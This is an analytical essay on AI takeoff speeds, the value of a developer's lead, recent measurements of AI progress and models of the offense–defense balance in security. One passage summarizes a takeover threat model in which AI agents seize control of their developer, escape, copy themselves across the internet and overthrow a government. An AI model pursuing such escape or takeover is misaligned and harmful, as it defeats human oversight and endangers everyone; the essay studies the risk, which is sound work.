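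They were partly answering different questions. *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. We can infer a lot from this definition about the years before the most powerful AI arrives, but it sets no limit on how fast things move afterward. *Soft-hard takeoff* proposes separating the shape of progress before the threshold from the speed after it, and expresses uncertainty about whether Christiano and MIRI disagreed about the speed at all. The narrow-window argument is about the speed after the threshold, so it could be correct even if AI had already changed the world enormously before the explosion began.

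### Short windows and blurred thresholds

A continuous rise can still give the leader a chance to act if it is fast enough. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) thought that a small group could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, though this seemed less likely than with one. Christiano himself described a fast continuous rise in 2021, in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, all the later doublings happen within twelve months of the first.

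Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path three months behind:

| Months after the first doubling | Leader's research speed | Follower's research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4× | 2× |
| 9 | 8× | 4× |
| 10.5 | 16× | 4× |
| 11.25 | 32× | 4× |

For the first ten and a half months, the leader's research is never more than twice as fast as the follower's. In the following three weeks, the ratio rises from four to eight. The leader has a window to act, but if it waited until its superiority was obvious, it would have no time to build anything. To use the window, it would have to prepare during the months when the follower still looked like an equal.

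Other possible triggers, such as the point at which AI has replaced all human researchers, are blurred but may still be useful. *Takeoff speeds* argues that nothing dramatic would happen at that point, because the last people to leave would have been adding only modestly to the output. Yudkowsky objected that this is a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how computers stopped needing people to play Go well.

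Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between them. He argues that it makes sense to speak of a point at which AI has clearly begun improving itself, with people less and less involved and every reason to expect further acceleration, even though the process has no exact starting time.

A leader can use such a point only if informed people stop disagreeing about whether it has passed before the leader has to act. In the trigger example, the leader had to start before month 8. If informed people could date the replacement of human researchers anywhere between months 5 and 7, even the most cautious would agree in time. If they could still disagree until month 10, the skeptics could prevail until it was too late.

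The overseers have less information than the company's own staff, and they may be replaced during the process. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers a path on which AI transforms the economy before AGI arrives. Governments may then struggle to keep up, and quite different groups may be in power by the end. Officials who agreed at the start on when to act might have no say when that point came.

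### Single interventions in complex systems

Some people doubt that one well-timed intervention ever settles a complicated situation. In a long debate in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one commenter wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because it divides a continuous range of actions in two. The commenter also argued that the term encourages people to look for heroic plans, when complex systems are mostly made safer in other ways, and challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

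A defender of the concept, apparently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replied that these objections were far too general. He argued that a rule that heroism rarely matters doesn't help people recognize a real exception, and that AGI has no close precedent. He also denied that any smooth process would lead to a good future without major deliberate actions.

The first commenter said this misrepresented the claim, and compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defense, so that one failure doesn't spread. The commenter accepted that an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the reactor, and claimed only that most safety comes from other kinds of work.

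The comparison supports the case for a gradual process only if some failures are survivable. Engineers can improve the remaining plants after an accident at one of them, but a global catastrophe would leave nobody able to add another layer of defense. The Chernobyl example also raises a problem for planning a decisive act, since the armed team would have had to know in advance which night the accident would happen.

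The same commenter thought safety might improve without any event that people recognized as important at the time. For instance, developers may find that well-aligned systems also perform better, though the commenter didn't think this would be enough by itself. If safety improves this way, the lack of a clear moment to act is mainly a problem for those who plan to act alone.

### Christiano in 2018 and in 2026

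In November 2026, Christiano made a forecast that might seem to contradict his earlier view. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

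The danger Christiano described comes from AI taking over more and more of AI research. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it, escapes, spreads billions of copies of itself across the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. He called it urgent to find out whether such systems were three, six or twelve months away. He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, since a company whose rivals have stolen its best system can no longer risk slowing down.

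Most of this is compatible with continuous progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* had already labeled Christiano's view "continuous, but fast", and doublings that take six months, then three months, then six weeks would produce much the same year that he now fears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, judged that the world Christiano described was, apart from the timing, remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016.

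Christiano's forecast about the economy fits less well. World output would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and it has grown far more slowly than that. If superintelligence arrived within a year and then doubled world output in a single year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 definition, even if every measure of capability had risen smoothly. In 2018 he also expected powerful AI to arrive in a world already visibly in upheaval, which would have given overseers at least a rough signal.

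He no longer seems to count on such a signal. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong, which is a reason to stop early rather than wait for proof. But support for stopping may also come late. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, one objection to pausing now was that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

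A pause could also make later progress less smooth. In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. The longer a pause keeps developers from using abilities that are already available, the more abruptly progress may resume when the pause ends.

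## What measurements since 2023 show about speed and continuity

Since 2023, researchers have tracked AI progress by the length of tasks AI can complete, by indexes that combine many tests into one score, and by how well models predict unseen text. Each measure helps show how fast AI is improving, whether the pace is increasing, and whether any of the improvement came in sudden jumps.

Progress can be fast without accelerating. A capability that doubles every four months is improving very quickly, but researchers usually call it accelerating only if the doubling time gets shorter. If an index's scores rise along a straight line, progress on it accelerates only when the line gets steeper.

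### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and it mostly uses the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

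*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *H*.

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced employee might need much less. The AI's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on each task varies. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours,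 it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the reported rate, but the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

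The pace doesn't seem to have changed during 2026. When METR revised its task set early in the year, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a large part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from attempting tasks. By November there was no sign of that slowdown or of further acceleration.

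With a six-month lead, the leader's horizon is 1.8 times as long as the follower's if horizons double every seven months, and 3.2 times if they double every 3.6 months. It isn't clear how much power an AI gains from a horizon three times as long, since that depends on which new tasks it can do.

Measurement errors would change the estimated time horizons more than their growth trend. In March, METR (2026) examined its own modeling choices and found that correcting for uncertain task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. If the same correction applied to the newest models, their estimate would fall from 27 hours to 19, which is about half a doubling, or less than two months of progress. A 60% cut would amount to nearly five months. That would be a serious error in predicting when models will reach a given threshold,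 but only a much larger error could cancel out a tenfold yearly increase.

The choice of tasks is a more important limitation. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning. The November update added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI.

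Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But if judgment improves more slowly than coding, people will remain the bottleneck in AI research for longer than we would expect from a 27-hour horizon. Designing useful evaluations is part of AI research, and a careful leader would need that skill to check whether its own AI is trustworthy.

### Acceleration across several measures

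Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures: its own Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems). It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including a straight line, a straight line with a bend, and a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It then checked which curve best predicted later results from earlier ones, mainly over the following six months.

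Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The first reasoning models, released in 2024, brought a one-off jump, and progress was then two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures almost as well.

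WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on conditions like these. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, the three measures that did accelerate all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

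### METR inside Anthropic

Public tests can show that progress has sped up, but they provide little evidence about the cause. If AI itself is responsible, better AI could bring still faster progress. To investigate the cause, METR sent staff to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

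METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or near 3 would not have surprised it. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

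When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to well-known tests less than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, and that AI multiplies this speed by about 1.7. That effect is large, given that it was barely noticeable two years ago, but it is far below the eightfold jump in software progress that Forethought assumes, as the median in its model, once AI fully automates research.

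*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that analysis.

Redactions weaken much of the public case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible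 interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence about which its own researchers were very uncertain. The redactions are also a small piece of evidence about leads, since Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals.

In the earlier example of triggers for a decisive act, three months spent confirming that AI had doubled the speed of research used up the leader's entire margin. METR needed eleven weeks and unusually good access, and its estimate still ranged from a modest speedup to a tripling.

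Even with a threshold set in advance, it was unclear whether Anthropic's models had crossed it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on July 15. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15, by which time a developer with a three-month lead would have lost it.

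### A single step or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview scored well above earlier models, and some people thought Anthropic's scores showed one large improvement rather than a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with the same pace before and after, but he argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Adding the latest ones raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

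dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and favored a combination. In one version, the scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and scored within two points of them. They are probably different versions of the same underlying models, in which case they add less evidence than two separate models would.

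The readings lead to different expectations for the next year:

| Reading | Progress in the next year, in years at the earlier pace | What a three-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One step at Mythos, then the old slope | 1.0 | 3 months |
| A step, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 1.6 | 4.9 months |
| No step, and a slope 1.9 times as steep | 1.9 | 5.7 months |

dprkay and Mowshowitz agree that a step alone doesn't fit, so the live disagreement is between the last two rows. For someone planning around a three-month lead, the difference is less than a month of progress.

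The cause of the steeper slope matters more. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Each company's rate of improvement on the public Epoch index has roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

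This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, especially since nobody credits AI assistance for the 2024 speedup. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But it also saw internal data that nostalgebraist could not, including how much compute Anthropic spent on reinforcement learning, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. More data should help distinguish the two explanations. After a one-time change in training methods, Anthropic's scores would rise along a new straight line, while with a feedback loop strong enough to matter, the slope would keep increasing.

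### Pretraining loss

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and only afterward through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how well it has learned to predict. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text of *N* tokens, the tester computes

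loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen code from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), hoped that developers would use the measure in shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about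 17% at the later one.

At those rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, more than in the three or four years before it. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would suggest a slowdown. The speedup is four to ten times, depending on how METR draws the lines, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

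### Explanations for the break

The ratio of seven depends as much on slow progress before 2026 as on fast progress since. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

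gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break shows delayed research arriving all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it completed a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that another five or six months passed before OpenAI had the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one more training run at the largest scale. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, it could use chips and ideas that had been accumulating. On this account, ordinary human research could explain the curve without any help from AI.

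If OpenAI had spread the same gains evenly over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss would have fallen by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the early rate and less than a third of the recent one. If gw's explanation is right, the fall should therefore slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas an acceleration driven by AI would continue.

Anthropic's data partly support gw. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because its loss had kept falling in earlier years. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI's long stall made its break look sharper. But Anthropic had no comparable stall and still seems to have sped up somewhat,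 so OpenAI's backlog probably isn't the full explanation. The two companies' slopes can't be compared directly because they used different texts.

The break could also come partly from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is short. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a text has 100 tokens under the old system and a model's loss on it is 0.50 per token. If the new system divides the same text into 90 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.56, because each token is harder to guess. The difference would hide more than two years of progress at the early rate.

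An uncorrected change of this kind would make the trend before 2026 look too flat and so exaggerate the ratio of seven. But it couldn't have produced a break in February 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. A change in the training data is a more plausible explanation for the break. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better, even if it had improved much less at everything else.

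### Why the capability indexes show no matching break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's similar index has a break at the same time, although test scores should have shown it if OpenAI's models had suddenly begun improving seven times as fast. METR researchers suggested a reason on December 5, in a short note that had less review than METR's full reports. As Techkoll summarizes it, models differ both in their pretraining and in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Test scores depend on both, and the balance between them has changed from one OpenAI model to another.

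Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan has seen the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability scores but hardly changed loss.

METR's explanation could account for a smooth index even though the two processes behind it were uneven. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models learned to make better use of long answers while pretraining barely improved. In 2026 pretraining improved quickly. For the total to keep rising at a steady rate, gains from longer answers must have slowed at about the same time. That is possible, since OpenAI may have moved staff and chips from work on longer answers to pretraining. But it is a convenient coincidence, and METR offers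 it only as a hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that a given fall in loss raises the index less than the earlier relationship between them suggested.

Either way, the sevenfold figure is a poor estimate of pace for calculating what a lead is worth, because it describes one stage of training at one company. Despite their faults, the capability indexes come closer to measuring what a finished model can do.

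### Forecasts compared with events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In February 2026, the project graded the scenario against events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace had continued, a development predicted for 20 months after the start would have taken about 31.

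By November, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* put the acceleration caused by AI about five months ahead of the scenario, a change from the project's earlier view. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

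The February grade and the November update are compatible. The grade covered only the scenario's first ten months, most of them before Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. It also compared many kinds of prediction, while the five-month figure concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research. The update's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so it provides little independent support for METR's assessment of Anthropic.

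Other forecasters had also expected less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

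These revisions are large compared with the leads involved. Within nine months, the same forecasters first judged their scenario too fast, then judged part of it too slow, and moved a central date by more than a year. A leader with a six-month lead can't reliably plan an act around the date its AI will be ready if well-informed forecasters revise that date by twice as much.

### Jumps and smooth curves

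The public record shows changes in the rate of progress and some modest jumps, but nothing close to a single leap from weak AI to overwhelming AI. By AI Impacts' yardstick for jumps, OpenAI's loss improved in nine months by more than five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, the largest departure from trend in any of these measures. That improvement was spread over several models, though, and test scores showed no matching break. Reasoning models brought a real jump in 2024, after which progress continued at a faster rate. So far, the evidence favors Christiano's expectation of continuous progress, and it fits his "fast" version better than a slow one.

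An index can rise smoothly even when individual AI abilities appear abruptly. For example, an index might average 40 abilities, each of which goes from complete failure to complete success overnight. If one arrives each month, the index rises by a steady 2.5 points a month for more than three years. One of those abilities might be taking over a well-defended network, and it would add the same 2.5 points as any other. Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear pile also combines a steady trend with an abrupt change, so smooth averages don't refute it.

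Index points also have no natural size. A higher score usually means a better model, but a ten-point gain at one level may not represent as much improvement as the same gain at another, so whether a line looks straight or curved depends partly on the scale the index's designers chose. Time horizons have a more meaningful unit, but they place a 20-hour task far above ten two-hour tasks, even though a company might be able to replace the first with the second.

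Most of the points on these charts are released models. Releases may be months apart, and the charts can't show whether an ability grew steadily between them or appeared within a week on a developer's own computers. METR's chart of Anthropic's models includes a few unreleased ones, which were enough to change how people read the slope.

The existing data also cannot distinguish between growth patterns with very different long-term outcomes. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, four doublings take 14.4 months. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, four take 13.4 months. METR's margins of error are too wide to distinguish the two patterns with confidence. But if nothing stopped the growth, the time horizon would become infinite after six years in the second pattern, while it would always remain finite in the first. Epoch AI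 had the same problem when several of its curves fitted equally well.

All of these measurements come from years when people still directed AI research and supplied much of the judgment. We can't tell from them whether the returns parameter *r* will be above or below 1 in the period that matters most to a decisive act, when AI does all of that work. The curve could be smooth up to that point in either case.

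## How the balance between attack and defense works

A long lead and a fast takeoff can make one developer far stronger than its rivals. Whether it has any reason to use that strength against them depends on the offense–defense balance, which compares the cost of protection with the cost of attack.

### A ratio of costs

The concept comes from the study of war. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, trace it to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who suggested judging whether attack is easier than defense by how much each side gets for its money, or by how much a side gains by moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later treated the gain from moving first separately and defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader needs $3 million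 of forces to beat $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defense has the advantage.

This ratio doesn't measure which side is stronger or how much damage an attack does. An invader with ten times the defender's budget will win even at a ratio of 3 to 1, and a terrorist group with no money may achieve nothing even where attack is very cheap. Defacing websites costs almost nothing and preventing it everywhere would be very expensive, but the owners can usually restore their pages within hours.

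Confusing the offense–defense balance with the damage done in conflicts makes history hard to interpret. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, was reassured by a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no obvious long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* agrees that this suggests some kind of stability, but objects that deaths don't measure the balance. Two states that could destroy each other overnight may never dare to fight, so deaths could stay low even when attack has an overwhelming advantage.

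There is also no single balance for a whole field such as computer security. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. Estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by a factor of a million. The balance looks extreme in some narrow cases, such as when attackers hide new flaws in what look like helpful bug fixes. According to research cited in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), this costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, though the figure applies only to that method.

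Lohn's collection includes the arguments that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defense. Both can be true, because defenses that usually stop an attacker with a specific target can still fail against one who will settle for any target. Suppose a company has five layers of defense, and each independently stops 80% of attacks. Only about one attack in 3,000 gets through all five, so an attack on that particular company will probably fail. But someone who attacks 10,000 such companies has a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

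### How the balance changes with spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the balance for a given technology can change when both sides spend more. If $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defense, it doesn't follow that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because invaders can walk around it. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, probably in part because of cost, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940.

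Their model of an invasion shows the effect. Suppose a front has ten points where an attacker might break through, each with room for 10,000 soldiers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills a few points with soldiers and loses two for every defender it meets there.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
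|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The armies are equal in every row. Tripling both helps the attacker, because it can now overwhelm three thinly held points instead of one. At 50,000 soldiers each, the defender has enough at every point to stop an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect many other kinds of conflict to follow the same pattern, in which attack gains first and defense later.

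AI makes this pattern more important. A developer can copy a program that finds software flaws, or run it for longer, at little extra cost. Better AI therefore has much the same effect as a large increase in spending by both sides. Whether that helps attackers or defenders depends partly on how much both were already spending.

### A model with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe also modeled the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *p*, and defenders find and fix each one with the same probability. A flaw is usable if the attackers find it and the defenders miss it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

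100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Found by attackers | Fixed by defenders | Still usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each have a low probability *p* of finding any given flaw, they mostly find different ones, so better tools for both sides give attackers more flaws to use. Once *p* exceeds 0.5, further improvements let defenders remove usable flaws faster than attackers discover new ones.

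The model also gives the ratio of defenders' work to attackers' work. If defenders have fixed 50 of the 100 flaws, attackers need to find only two to expect one that still works, so defenders have done 25 times as much work. If defenders have fixed 99, attackers need to find all 100 to expect one that still works, so the two sides have done about the same amount of work.

The expected number of usable flaws can understate the risk, because attackers may need only one. At *p* = 0.9, they are almost certain to have at least one. At 0.99, they still have a 63% chance, and the chance falls to 10% only at about 0.999. Where a single break-in could cause a catastrophe, defense has to be nearly complete before it provides much safety.

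To simplify their model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that one side's discoveries are unrelated to the other's, that nobody adds new flaws, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. They also treat finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it. They checked that correlated discoveries and diminishing returns don't remove the basic pattern, and correlation helps defenders. If both sides used the same AI and it always found the same flaws, the defenders would fix everything the attackers knew about. Human searchers seem to find few of the same flaws, but automated tools may overlap more.

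The assumption that no new flaws appear is harder to justify, since programmers write new code every day. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) allows for new flaws. In its example, AI quadruples both the rate at which flaws appear and the speed at which attackers work. If defenders don't use AI as well, successful attacks increase disproportionately. The outcome in the last row of the table is possible only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them.

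The delay between finding a flaw and fixing it matters too. In one version of the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers multiply once a flaw becomes known among them. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they patch them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers grow by 8% a day, while defenders discover 10% of hidden flaws and patch 12% of known ones each day. The expected number of attacks is then finite. If AI doubles the attackers' growth rate to 16% and triples the patching rate to 36%, but raises the discovery rate only to 15%, the expected number becomes infinite in the model. Although patching has sped up the most, attackers now multiply faster than defenders discover flaws.

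Attackers may also give up if the search stops being worthwhile. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) derives the point at which this happens. In simplified notation, attackers stop searching when

*f* × *g* > *v* × *e*

where *f* is how fast defenders find flaws, *g* is how fast they fix them, *v* is what each day inside the system is worth to the attacker, and *e* is how much searching the attacker can do per dollar. If AI makes finding, fixing and attacking all ten times as fast, the left side grows a hundredfold and the right side tenfold, so defenders gain. If fixing doesn't speed up, each side grows tenfold and nothing changes.

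Improving defense can at first make attackers search harder for flaws. If the speed of fixing stays constant, their effort rises until the left side reaches a quarter of the right side. At that point attackers still reach a flaw first half the time, though their chances have fallen throughout. A rise in attempted attacks therefore does not prove that defense is failing.

The formula works best for thieves, who want a profit. For someone who wants to destroy as much as possible, *v* could be so large that no affordable defense would deter them from searching. Such a person would stop only when they ran out of money or were caught.

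### Software and biology

Defenders have several advantages in software. They own the code, can inspect all of it, and can rewrite it. Once they fix a flaw properly, it stays fixed. They can copy the fix to a million machines for almost nothing, although many of the machines' owners are slow to install it.

The human body can't be patched like software. To protect people from a new pathogen, researchers have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug while the pathogen spreads. If infections double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took much longer than that to produce. A vaccine against one pathogen may not work against the next, and there are far more than 100 possible pathogens.

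Garfinkel and Dafoe mention pathogens only as a case for future research, but their general conditions help in analyzing them. Defense eventually wins if full protection at any one point stops an attack there, and if enough spending can protect every point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its missile, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one through on average, and 1,000 facing 1,000 let through 100. A solid wall of interceptors would prevent this, but the interceptors would get in each other's way.

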